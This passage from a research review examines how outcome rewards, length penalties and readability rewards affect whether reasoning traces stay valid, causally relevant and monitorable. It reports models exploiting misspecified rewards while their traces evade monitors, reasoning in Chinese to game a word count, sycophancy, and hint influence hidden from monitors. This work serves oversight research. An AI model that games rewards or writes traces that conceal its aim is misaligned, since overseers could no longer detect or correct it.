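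The effect disappears if a shortcut works equally well. If invalid traces also succeed 90% of the time, the average reward is 0.9 and both advantages are zero. If the shortcut works better than valid reasoning, training favours the shortcut. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes such an experiment, in which arithmetic problems came with a hint that was right 75% of the time in training. If a model's own calculations are right 60% of the time and it copies the hint in half its rollouts, copying has an advantage of +0.075 and calculating has an advantage of −0.075. In the experiment, accuracy under ordinary reinforcement learning levelled off near 75%, as expected if the model had learned to follow the hints.

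The proof also concerns only the average invalid trace, so training can still reward particular kinds of bad reasoning. In the pens example, 10 of the 100 rollouts reach 8 through trace B's lucky subtraction and 40 are wrong. If the wrong ones are all invalid, invalid traces succeed 20% of the time and have an average advantage of −0.4, but trace B has the same +0.4 as trace A. Once training has removed the wrong answers, α and β are both 1 and training does nothing to make trace B less likely. Wen and colleagues expect the gap between α and β to widen during training, though they accept that training can reinforce bad reasoning that happens to give right answers.

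### Are the traces more valid after training?

To test their argument, Wen and colleagues replaced pass@k with *CoT-Pass@K*, the probability that at least one of K samples has both a right answer and a valid trace. For example, if a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, and one in five of those answers has a valid trace, its pass@64 is 96% but its CoT-Pass@64 is 47%.

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using DAPO, and used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to judge each trace several times. Under pass@k, the original model caught up with the trained one as the number of samples grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the reasoning to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024, even when a trace counted as correct only if the judge approved it every time.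 The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, where the original model already found valid solutions within a few attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the trained model showed no improvement.

So some of the original model's successes at large k were probably right answers with bad reasoning. The estimate of how many depends on the judge. Mittal and Arike found that model judges fault many correct solutions when they read them whole, and a judge distilled from a reasoning model might prefer traces written in that model's style. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand, but only on a selection of problems. Yue and colleagues read some traces themselves and found valid ones from the original model on most of the few AIME questions they checked.

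Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training to see when the traces improved. The share of right answers with a valid trace rose from the first steps onward. After 180 steps, the trained model was almost always right on easier questions, which the original model had solved at least once in 64 attempts, but a substantial share of its right answers still had flawed traces. As with trace B, training can no longer correct these traces once no wrong answers are left.

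Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO and asked GPT-4o to mark false premises, misapplied rules, arithmetic mistakes and formatting errors in the traces. They call a trace *coherent* if it has none of these errors. A valid trace is always coherent, but they warn that a coherent trace may still not be a valid solution.

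On questions that both the original and trained models got right, coherence improved after training, reaching as much as 96%. On questions that only the trained model got right, about 85% of its traces were coherent, compared with 0% for the original model. This second comparison is misleading because Samineni and colleagues counted a trace as coherent only when its answer was right, so the original model had to score zero. As a judge of traces, GPT-4o also correctly classified only 57.8% of a human-labelled set. Half of that set contained no errors, so always answering "no errors" would have scored 50%. The study is therefore weak evidence even for an improvement in coherence.

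*FaithRL* (2026), however, reports that training with ordinary GRPO did not meaningfully raise the share of reasoning steps that the paper's checks accepted as faithful.

### Right answers that teach the model little

On some questions, a model may have to learn mostly from right answers reached through bad reasoning. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied questions that a model at first solved less than 10% of the time. They call a question *unlearnable* if the model produced at least one right answer during training but solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. To reduce noise, they trained each model three times and counted only questions that were unlearnable in all three runs.

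| Model | Training problems | Unlearnable (% of hard questions) | Learned (%) | No right answer during training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MATH, levels 1–4 | 30.2 | 25.6 | 23.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH, levels 3–5 | 21.9 | 31.6 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | DeepScaleR | 16.7 | 14.2 | 47.2 |

Chen and colleagues then used GPT-5-mini to score the reasoning in rollouts with right answers, taking 100 questions from each group for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Before training, the reasoning on unlearnable questions was already worse than on the hard questions the model would later learn. The gap widened during training because reasoning improved on the learnable questions but stayed poor on many of the unlearnable ones.

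In one example, the model had to find the volume of a region in which no coordinate could be negative. It described the region as a square with corners at negative coordinates, gave the square an area of 256, and multiplied by an unexplained one-eighth to get 32, the correct answer. The response earns a full reward because its answer is right, even though the method is of no use on other problems.

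A shortage of right answers does not seem to be the main reason the unlearnable questions fail to improve. Chen and colleagues gave every question one right and seven wrong rollouts per update, reusing earlier successes where necessary, and these questions still did not improve. Loosening the clipping and removing the reference-model penalty did not help either. The right rollouts on these questions moved the model's weights in directions that had little in common with the updates from other questions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents these questions badly and that reinforcement learning has trouble fixing this.

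The experiments show a limit to Wen and colleagues' argument, because even if sound reasoning has the advantage on average, the model has to produce some of it before training can make it more common. They do not establish that bad reasoning makes a question unlearnable, since a poor representation could cause both the bad reasoning and the failure to improve.

### When the answer does not need the trace

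A trace can be sound and still have no effect on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this directly. Their first measure, *causal importance of reasoning* (CIR), cuts a trace off after each token and records how likely the model then is to give its eventual answer. If p_k is that probability after k tokens and p_T is the probability after the full trace of T tokens, then:

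CIR = (1/T) · Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose trace A has ten tokens, and the probability of answering 8 is 0.6 for the first five and 1 after that. With logarithms to base 2, each of the first five tokens contributes 0.24 and the rest contribute nothing, so CIR is about 0.12. In trace C, the answer was already fixed at 8 before the model began writing, so the probability is 1 throughout and CIR is zero. CIR is higher when the answer becomes likely only near the end of the trace.

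Their second measure, *sufficiency of reasoning* (SR), tests whether the trace is complete enough for someone else to follow. A program removes the final answer from the trace, and GPT-4o-mini works out an answer from what is left, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. Yu and colleagues call this a permissive test, since a trace can pass with some steps missing. A trace with bad steps can also pass. Trace B would, because "12 − 3 = 9, 9 − 1" leads to 8 with or without the question.

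Qwen2.5-3B was trained separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated problems and puzzles. Accuracy generally rose, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, meaning that cutting the trace short made little difference to the answer. Traces on these tasks often shrank to vague plans. On futoshiki, a number puzzle, a Llama 3.2 model ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

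Yu and colleagues suspected that the model didn't need a trace on these tasks, so they trained it again to answer directly. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, direct answering did better by about 5 percentage points on average. Where either measure had ended high, training with traces did 18 points better. Outcome training therefore seems to have kept traces useful mainly where they helped the model get the answer.

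*RFEval* (2026), which tests models by inserting altered reasoning, also concludes that reinforcement learning after pre-training can make reasoning less faithful. It finds that accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness.

### Two remedies for empty traces

Yu and colleagues' first remedy was to show the model some good traces before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended near zero and asked o3-mini to write out solutions as if teaching a student. They then fine-tuned the model on the reasoning text alone, leaving out the answers, so that it would learn a way of working and not the solutions themselves. The approximate results after reinforcement learning were:

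| Example traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% in the runs with more examples. Written reasoning therefore helped on some of these tasks, but the model had not found a useful way to do it. This fits another of the paper's results, that tasks with higher CIR or SR before training tended to have higher scores afterwards.

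The second remedy needs no expert traces. Yu and colleagues added either the CIR score or the SR score to the outcome reward. Rewarding one generally improved the other, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. The improvement in the unrewarded score is better evidence that the traces improved than the improvement in the rewarded one.

A model could also exploit the SR reward by copying the question into its trace, because the trace would then contain everything the verifier needed. Yu and colleagues tested a stricter version of SR that removes restatements of the question, and the gains remained. A model could raise its CIR score by staying undecided until late in the trace, without revealing any more about why it chose its answer. The CIR formula does not require the influential part of the trace to be a good explanation.

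### Does training make models disclose more?

Results from tests with planted hints are more encouraging for reasoning models. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that when a hint influenced the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the DeepSeek model without reasoning training. But R1's training had other stages too, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from rewarding right answers.

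Following a model through training is a better test, and Anthropic did this in its hint study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) cite that study and work by Guan and colleagues as evidence that monitorability often rises early in outcome training, then levels off or falls. They call the early rise a "free gift" because training does not directly reward it.

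Xiong and colleagues tested when this happens, using Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They trained both with GRPO for 800 steps on different kinds of data, rewarding only accuracy and format. They then measured monitorability mostly with planted hints, scored by g-mean². The table gives the average change for the two models on science, programming and some general questions:

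| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All domains | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The table probably exaggerates the contrast between early and late training. The first column shows the gain from the starting model's score to the best score in the first 300 steps, and the second shows any further gain over that best score. Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the early gain and reduces the later one.

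The effect on monitorability varied with the kind of training data. Instruction-following data, where an answer must satisfy stated constraints, gave the largest early gain, and a mixture of all domains gave the most lasting one. Training Qwen3-4B on science questions reduced monitorability slightly on science and much more on programming. Both models scored highest when they received further training on instruction-following data after 600 steps on other data. These runs had 1,200 steps in all, so the extra training may account for some of their lead.

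The relation between accuracy and monitorability varied by model and subject, and was sometimes negative. For the smaller model, training only on instruction-following data improved monitorability but substantially lowered performance on other tasks.

Xiong and colleagues looked inside the models for an explanation. Checkpoints whose outputs varied less were usually more monitorable, perhaps because reasoning that follows a few regular patterns is easier to read. Monitorability also tended to be higher when the model attended more to the prompt while writing its trace and answer, and lower when it attended more to the trace while writing its answer. The hints are in the prompt, so a model may get better at mentioning them without relying more on its trace.

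They tested this possibility by changing the conclusion of a trace and checking whether the answer changed with it. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints that did well on the hint tests usually did well on this test too. The results agreed less consistently for the smaller model, so a rise in disclosure does not always indicate a rise in dependence.

### When the reward does not match the task

In most of these experiments, the reward matched what the prompt asked for. Yan and Hewitt studied what happens to traces under *reward misspecification*, when the reward pays for something other than the stated task. They used gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, and gave each model three tasks:

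- **Length:** The prompt set a word limit, but the model earned a reward only by exceeding it.
- **Judging:** The model had to compare answers from Gemini and Claude that people had liked equally. The reward was highest for strongly preferring Gemini's.
- **Programming:** The prompt asked for a correct program, but the reward went to programs that passed some of the ten tests and failed others.

Each task also had a control model, trained with the same prompts and a correct reward. By the end of training, models with the wrong reward exploited it in 87% of rollouts on average, compared with 5% for the controls. A monitor based on GPT-5.6-luna read the traces and flagged only 18% of the rollouts in which a model exploited the reward. Replacing a weaker monitor, GPT-4.1-mini, with this one raised the average scores by only about 0.1 and made almost no difference on the judging task, where the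 traces seldom mentioned a preference for Gemini.

The traces mostly still discussed the task in the prompt. On the length task, for example, models planned to stay within the limit and then wrote up to three times as much. Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that a model tends to reason about its prompt, while training shapes its output to earn the reward. The prompt never mentioned the real reward, and a model could earn it without mentioning it either. If a trace about obeying the word limit comes before an overlong answer, training makes both more likely.

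Average monitorability remained low even after Yan and Hewitt removed the conflict between prompt and reward by dropping the word limit from the length prompts. It improved for gpt-oss-120b, whose traces listed so many topics that the monitor could guess the answer would be long, but it fell for the other two models.

Some traces influenced the output without revealing the model's aim. Yan and Hewitt gave traces from the misaligned models to the original models, which had never trained on the wrong reward. On the length task, the original models exceeded the limit 85% to 93% of the time, although it was set so that only about a tenth of their usual responses would exceed it. The traces caused long answers by listing many things to cover, which a monitor looking for an intention to break the limit could easily miss. On the programming task, some traces included a draft of the faulty program,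 which the monitor could check, but in certain runs the traces shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

### Training with a description of the reward

Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to put a description of the actual reward into the prompt during training. The method does not require anyone to know in advance what is wrong with the reward:

1. During a first training run, they saved outputs and their rewards for 50 separate questions.
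2. They gave another model the outputs from the five questions whose rewards varied most, and asked it for eight possible descriptions of what the reward favoured.
3. They put each description in the original model's prompt and kept the one that raised its reward most.
4. They started training again from the original model, adding the description to the prompt for half of the rollouts on each question. The updates trained the model to produce the resulting traces and answers without the description.

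When only half of the rollouts include the description, those that mention the reward tend to score higher than those that don't, and training makes such traces more common. In early experiments, every prompt included the description and nearly every trace mentioned the reward, whether the answer scored well or badly, so training did not favour traces that mentioned it.

The monitor then flagged 85% of the rollouts that exploited the reward, up from 18%. Some traces were explicit, including one with the line "We need to produce buggy solution". Average monitorability rose from 0.13 to 0.37 on one metric and from 0.17 to 0.59 on the other.

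The two metrics score a monitor's flag differently when a model trained on the wrong reward tries to exploit it and fails. A program that fails all ten tests gets no reward, so it does not count as exploitation, even if its trace states a plan to write faulty code. The first metric therefore counts flagging that rollout as a mistake. The second measures only whether the monitor can tell which reward the model was trained on, so it counts the flag as correct. This is why the second metric rose much more on the programming task.

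Other false alarms were real mistakes. On the judging task, the correct reward favoured a tie, and its description told the model to aim for one regardless of quality. The monitor sometimes flagged control models that repeated this instruction. The remedy also improved neither monitorability score for gpt-oss-120b on the length task, although exploitation fell from 100% to 45% of rollouts.

The method may be most useful for finding faulty rewards. A developer can already see what has gone wrong from a description such as "favors the response authored by Gemini", and correcting the reward would be better than training a model to admit to exploiting it. More informative traces would still help when the developer cannot correct the reward or the description is too vague to show how to.

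### Why the results differ

Task difficulty explains some of the disagreement, though it affects the measures differently. When Yu and colleagues trained on the hardest problems in MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. On ReasoningGym, CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Training on hard problems encourages the model to use its trace, as long as it can learn to solve them.

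Xiong and colleagues found the opposite when they tested models with hints: the models were less monitorable on harder questions. They suggest that a model that cannot work out an answer may rely on the hint without saying so. The results are compatible because CIR measures whether the trace affects the answer, while the hint tests measure whether the trace mentions one particular influence. A trace can do one without the other, as in Bürger and colleagues' medical experiments.

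The difficulty of the training questions separately affects monitorability. When Xiong and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems that it solved in at least half of its attempts, its average monitorability reached 0.39, compared with 0.21 when they trained it on problems it solved less often. They attribute the lower score to the model having too few successes to settle on regular patterns. Chen and colleagues' unlearnable questions suggest another possible reason, which is that the few successes on hard questions may come from reasoning that is not worth repeating.

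The studies also start at different stages of training. Yu and colleagues used models with no previous training on long traces and limited their reasoning to 1,024 tokens, while Xiong and colleagues used models already fine-tuned on long traces. This difference can matter, because Yu and colleagues found that using 64 examples before reinforcement learning changed the result on tasks where traces had otherwise become almost empty. A similar reward can therefore preserve useful traces in one model but not in another.

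A model may write about the task in its prompt in much the same way even when training rewards something else. Its trace gives a monitor a fair idea of its aim if the reward accurately reflects that task, but is misleading if the reward does not. None of these studies varied difficulty, starting model and reward accuracy together, so they cannot show how much of the disagreement each factor explains.

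## What happens when traces are also rewarded for being short or readable?

An outcome reward depends only on the answer, so it affects the length and wording of a trace only indirectly. Many developers add another reward that scores the trace itself, usually to make it shorter and sometimes to make it easier to read.

### Why developers shorten traces

Long traces use more time, memory and computing power. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, measured an average of 5,560 tokens per response on MATH-500 from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They say that ordinary language models could solve many of the same questions in fewer than 1,000 tokens. Some of the extra length in reasoning models may come from GRPO's division by length rather than from the problems.

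The simplest remedy, called *budget forcing*, is to stop the model at a limit and make it answer immediately. This needs no training, but the model doesn't adjust its reasoning to the limit. In one of Hou and colleagues' examples, a model limited to 2,000 tokens used 453 of them on understanding the question and ran out before it found its mistake. After training with a limit, it used 166 tokens on that step and got the answer right.

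### Three ways to reward a short trace

ThinkPrune keeps the usual outcome reward but discards everything after the first L tokens. A rollout that hasn't given its answer by then earns nothing:

R = 1 if the first L tokens contain the right answer, and 0 otherwise

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target length in the prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", and vary the target from question to question during training. The user can then choose a length when asking a question. If n is the length of the response, the reward in their "exact" version is:

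R = [1 if right, 0 if wrong] − α · |target − n|

They set α to 0.0003, so each 1,000 tokens above or below the target costs 0.3. A "maximum" version treats the target as an upper limit:

R = [1 if right, 0 if wrong] · clip(α · (target − n) + 0.5, 0, 1)

"Clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. With the same α, a correct answer at the limit receives a reward of 0.5, and one that exceeds the limit by more than about 1,670 tokens receives 0.

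Kimi k1.5, a 2025 reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, learned from a reward that compares each rollout with others for the same question. As Lewis-Lim and colleagues give the formula, rollout i first gets a length score:

λ_i = 0.5 − (n_i − n_min) / (n_max − n_min)

The length score λ_i is 0.5 for the shortest rollout in the group and −0.5 for the longest. A right answer gets a reward of 1 + β · λ_i, where β sets the weight of the length score. A wrong answer gets β · λ_i if that is negative and 0 otherwise, so a short wrong answer gets no bonus.

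The table applies these rewards to five invented rollouts, with a ThinkPrune limit of 3,000 tokens, an L1 target of 1,000, and β = 1:

| Rollout | ThinkPrune | L1, exact | L1, maximum | Group length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 500 tokens | 1 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 1.50 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| Right, 3,500 tokens | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
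| Wrong, 3,000 tokens | 0 | −0.60 | 0 | −0.33 |

Once a trace fits within the limit, ThinkPrune does not reward shortening it further. The group reward always does, because the shortest right answer scores β more than the longest, whether they differ by 100 tokens or by 10,000. When every rollout is right, ordinary GRPO produces no update, but the group reward still produces one, which trains the model only to be brief.

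These rewards depend only on the number of tokens. In the pens example, a model like the one behind trace C, which settles on 8 before writing anything, could omit its trace without losing accuracy. That would remove a misleading calculation but leave the reader with no explanation. L1's exact reward can instead lengthen a trace, since a long target rewards the model for expanding the two lines of trace A into the forty lines of trace D.

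### What shortening costs in accuracy

Hou and colleagues trained three models on 2,470 competition problems, lowering the limit from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then to 2,000. The figures are averages over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 56.8 | 57.4 | 10,355 | 3,574 |
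| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | 65.7 | 63.2 | 5,914 | 3,370 |
| QwQ, 32 billion parameters | 85.6 | 82.4 | 8,763 | 4,494 |

Only the first model improved, and it was the only one with no earlier reinforcement learning. Some of its gain probably came from the reinforcement learning itself, so the other two rows are a better guide to how shortening affects accuracy. Hou and colleagues also allowed for some loss of accuracy when choosing models. From each run they took the version with the shortest responses, provided its accuracy on earlier AIME problems had not fallen by more than a tenth.

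Lowering the limit in stages worked better than going straight to 2,000 tokens for the two small models, but not for QwQ. All three models became briefer but still wrote more on hard questions, averaging more than 5,000 tokens on AIME 2024 problems when the testers allowed it.

Aggarwal and Welleck trained DeepScaleR with length targets between 100 and 4,000 tokens. On mathematics tests, the average response length was within about 3% of the target. Long and short responses can cancel out in this average, but individual lengths were usually close too. On other subjects, the error was 20% to 40%. With the exact reward, the model was about 1 percentage point less accurate than a copy trained without a length target, and with the maximum reward it matched that copy. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, it was 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than budget forcing.

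At least one commercial developer, the South Korean company Naver, has adopted the method. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), Naver trained its reasoning model on L1's exact reward for about 300 steps and on the maximum reward for about 100 more. The limits ranged from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, and the stated aim was practical and flexible deployment.

### Do short traces still help predict the model?

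*Chain of Thought Monitorability* warned in 2025 that a length penalty might make a model skip important reasoning steps. In October 2026, Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B with each of the three rewards on about 2,200 competition problems. They tested the exact form of L1 with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which makes five settings per model and 15 in all.

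They then measured simulatability gain, which is how much a trace helps a predictor guess the model's answers to related questions. The questions came from Mayne and colleagues' seven datasets, most of which ask for a prediction about a person, such as whether a patient has diabetes. The table leaves out two of the three L1 targets:

| Model and reward | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | Trace length on MATH-500 (tokens) | Simulatability gain (%) |
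|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 92 | 4,406 | 29.8 |
| ThinkPrune | 91 | 1,781 | 29.6 |
| Group length | 91 | 855 | 33.1 |
| L1, target 1,000 | 70 | 429 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 89 | 5,497 | 32.7 |
| ThinkPrune | 93 | 1,061 | 29.0 |
| Group length | 90 | 893 | 23.0 |
| L1, target 1,000 | 75 | 752 | 24.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, original | 92 | 5,050 | 38.4 |
| ThinkPrune | 93 | 3,410 | 38.5 |
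| Group length | 90 | 1,467 | 29.7 |
| L1, target 1,000 | 71 | 1,292 | 21.3 |

The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. But with the group reward, Qwen3-8B's traces on the prediction tasks became 65% shorter and the gain rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. The same reward lowered the gain considerably for the other two models.

Most of the loss came from the models' answers becoming less consistent, which lowers the maximum possible gain. For Qwen3-4B with the group reward, that maximum fell from 64.0% to 49.2%. The original traces had achieved 51% of their maximum, or 32.7%. At the same rate, the new traces would have achieved about 25.1%, but they achieved 23.0%. Lower consistency therefore explains about four fifths of the drop.

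By this calculation, consistency explained more than half the loss in 8 of the 11 settings. The three exceptions all used Qwen3-4B and included L1 with targets of 512 and 1,000 tokens, where consistency explained only about a quarter of the loss. Across the 15 settings, changes in the gain correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in trace length (0.46).

Olmo3-7B's predictions of diabetes show how this happens. The original model relied on blood glucose, answering "yes" for every patient with a diabetic level and "no" for 99% of the others. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered "yes" for 91% of patients with diabetic levels, about half of those with prediabetic levels, and a quarter of those with normal levels. Its traces still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. The simulatability gain on this dataset fell from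 76.7% to 11.8% because the model no longer reliably followed the rule its traces described.

Inconsistency doesn't explain everything. When a small change to the question changed the model's answer, the original models' traces lowered the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points. After training, the traces lowered it by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings. A reader most needs the trace when the answer changes, because assuming that it will stay the same gives the wrong prediction.

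It is less certain that length pressure caused the inconsistency. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared each trained model with its original, not with a copy trained on the same problems without a length reward. Training on competition mathematics might itself make a model less consistent at predicting diabetes. L1 also hurt performance much more here than in Aggarwal and Welleck's experiments. Olmo3-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 92% to 67% even with a target of 3,000 tokens, and its traces on that benchmark averaged only 1,422 tokens. The model's large drop in simulatability may partly reflect a training run that went badly.

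### Can a monitor still detect what influenced the answer?

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also planted two kinds of influence and used a monitor to look for them in the traces. Tests of sycophancy, where a model adjusts its answer to please the user, included information about the user's views. Medical questions included a sentence favouring a wrong option, such as a claim that most colleagues chose it.

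Sycophancy remained easy to detect. On the g-mean² scale, where 1 is perfect, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below the same model before training, even with traces up to 70% shorter. The shortest traces still began by summarising the user's profile and connecting it to the answer. Acknowledging an influence can take a single sentence, which may be why it remains in traces that omit longer explanations.

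On the medical questions, most scores fell by 0.1 or less. The exception was L1 with a target of 512 tokens, which lowered the score by more than 0.2 on all three models. On Qwen3-4B, for example, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The amount of compression mattered more than the final length. With this target, Olmo3-7B's traces were longer than Qwen3-8B's after ThinkPrune, but they scored 0.49 compared with 0.83.

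The two models' heavily shortened traces failed in different ways. With the 512-token target, Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the planted sentence, and the monitor classified the sentence as ignored in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B's traces more often mentioned the sentence as support for a conclusion they attributed to medical grounds, and the share of such cases rose from 11% to 37%. A trace that presents the colleagues as agreeing with the model gives a monitor little reason to suspect that they changed its answer.

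Some models also became easier to influence. The group reward raised the effect of one kind of medical suggestion on Olmo3-7B from 0.25 to 0.39, measured as the increase in the probability of the suggested answer. A monitorability score doesn't show this, because it measures only whether the trace reveals the influence. The monitor's instructions included the planted sentence, so these results don't show how well the monitor would find an influence it hadn't been told about.

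Earlier studies disagreed about length penalties. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found lower monitorability on toy tasks when they penalised traces above a fixed length. *Reasoning Under Pressure* (MacDermott and colleagues, 2025) found that penalising word count had no consistent effect. In the newer results, the effect depended on the model, the reward and how far the traces shrank, which makes the earlier disagreement less surprising.

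In MacDermott and colleagues' experiments, a reward meant only to shorten the traces also taught models to exploit the word count by reasoning in Chinese. This may have worked because Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a program that counts words by looking for spaces would count very few in a long passage.

### Rewarding readable language

R1-Zero mixed languages even without a length reward, so DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward for R1 to stop this. The reward is the share of words in the trace that are in the target language. DeepSeek reported that it slightly lowered performance, but kept it because it made the traces easier for people to read.

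Rewarding language as well as accuracy will probably lower accuracy somewhat, because the best policy for both together cannot be more accurate than the best policy for accuracy alone. R1's overall scores don't show how large this drop was, because fine-tuning on readable traces had already lowered its accuracy before DeepSeek applied the language reward.

Keeping to one language is also a narrow form of readability. A bilingual monitor could follow a clear trace that switched between English and Chinese. One of Yu and colleagues' models learned to write the placeholder "reasoning process here" instead of a trace, and this would get full marks for consistent English even though it contains no reasoning.

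*Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives a reason to expect readability to become a larger problem. In older training methods, people wrote or judged nearly all the text that shaped a model. Outcome rewards involve no such judgement, so extensive training on them might gradually weaken a model's habit of writing ordinary language. The paper cites earlier experiments in which models trained on outcomes drifted away from readable English. Pre-training works against this drift by giving models a strong tendency to use words as people do. R1-Zero is evidence that a reasoning model can drift this way, but it doesn't show how much more it would drift with further training.

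Rewarding traces for readability may make them less accurate about how the model reached its answer. According to the same paper, this could happen even without a reward on the trace. If training makes final answers look good to a preference model, the trace may change too, because the same weights produce both. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalising undesired content in traces can remove that content without stopping the behaviour.

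### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

The most extreme way to shorten a written trace is to stop using words. A language model normally turns its final internal vector into a probability for each possible next token, picks a token, and takes that token as its next input. Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, skips picking a token and feeds the vector back in as the next input. Researchers call this *latent reasoning*. A vector can hold more information than a token, and the model doesn't have to generate words that only make the text flow.

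Latent reasoning also removes the strongest pressure towards an informative trace, which is the need to write down intermediate results on hard problems. Feeding vectors back into the model gives it extra consecutive steps without any text, so it can work through even a very hard problem without writing anything a person can read.

One response is to train the model to translate its own vectors. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, start from questions x with answers y and written reasoning c. The model produces a series of vectors z, and training minimises the sum of an answer loss and a translation loss:

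−(1/|y|) · log p(y | x, z) − (1/|c|) · log p(c | z)

Here |y| and |c| are the numbers of tokens in the answer and the reasoning. The model doesn't see the question when it translates, so the vectors must contain enough information to reconstruct the reasoning.

Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, explain why an objective of this form is not enough. The answer loss can be low even if the model ignores z, because it may work out the answer from the question, which it can still see. Likewise, a low translation loss doesn't show that the answer uses what z contains. As with the text in trace C, a model could therefore store a sound derivation in its vectors but reach its answer another way.

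They tested two existing systems that learn from images of written reasoning. RoT reasons in continuous vectors, while DLR chooses from a fixed set of codes. On 300 school mathematics problems, Wei, Jiang and colleagues replaced or deleted the vectors just before the model answered, or hid the question from it at that point:

| Accuracy (%) | RoT | DLR | CALR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 43.0 | 53.0 | 64.3 |
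| Vectors from another problem | 42.0 | 53.0 | 1.4 |
| Vectors deleted | 1.0 | 51.0 | 0.8 |
| Question hidden | 2.0 | 1.0 | 61.9 |

DLR's answers hardly depended on its codes, although a decoder could recover 53% of the correct arithmetic steps from them. RoT needed vectors to be present, but vectors from a different problem worked just as well, and the decoder recovered only 1% of the steps. RoT's vectors seem to have acted as a signal to answer rather than a record of reasoning.

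Wei, Jiang and colleagues' method, CALR, trains the vectors using a separate answer model that never sees the question, so information about the problem can reach the answer only through the vectors. A fixed decoder must also be able to recover the written reasoning from them. In the version shown in the table, the final answer model can see the question, but training sometimes hides it so that the model learns to use the vectors. Swapping in another problem's vectors then ruined the model's accuracy, and the decoder recovered 74% of the arithmetic steps.

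These results alone don't rule out that the model works out the answer at once and stores it in the vectors alongside a derivation it never uses. The swap would still ruin its accuracy, because the vectors would contain the wrong answer. To test this, Wei, Jiang and colleagues paired problems that had the same final answer but different intermediate results. They replaced one block of vectors with the corresponding block from the paired problem, then let the model regenerate the later blocks. In 75% to 80% of cases, the answer changed to what the original problem's remaining steps would give when applied to the new intermediate result. This is like changing "4 packs" to "5 packs" in trace A and seeing the answer become 10.

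CALR's vectors therefore pass a test of causal dependence that many written traces fail, at least on these problems. However, CALR is still much less accurate than written reasoning. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, CALR scored 63.8% on the full set of school problems using 32 vectors, while the same model fine-tuned to write its reasoning scored 81.2% using about 127 tokens. On a version of the problems with much larger numbers, CALR scored 16.8% and written reasoning scored 53.4%.

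## Can a model be rewarded for traces that explain its answers?

A trace can be short and readable but unrelated to the answer. Several groups have therefore tried to reward models based on how much the answer depends on the trace, or how much a reader can learn about the answer from the trace.

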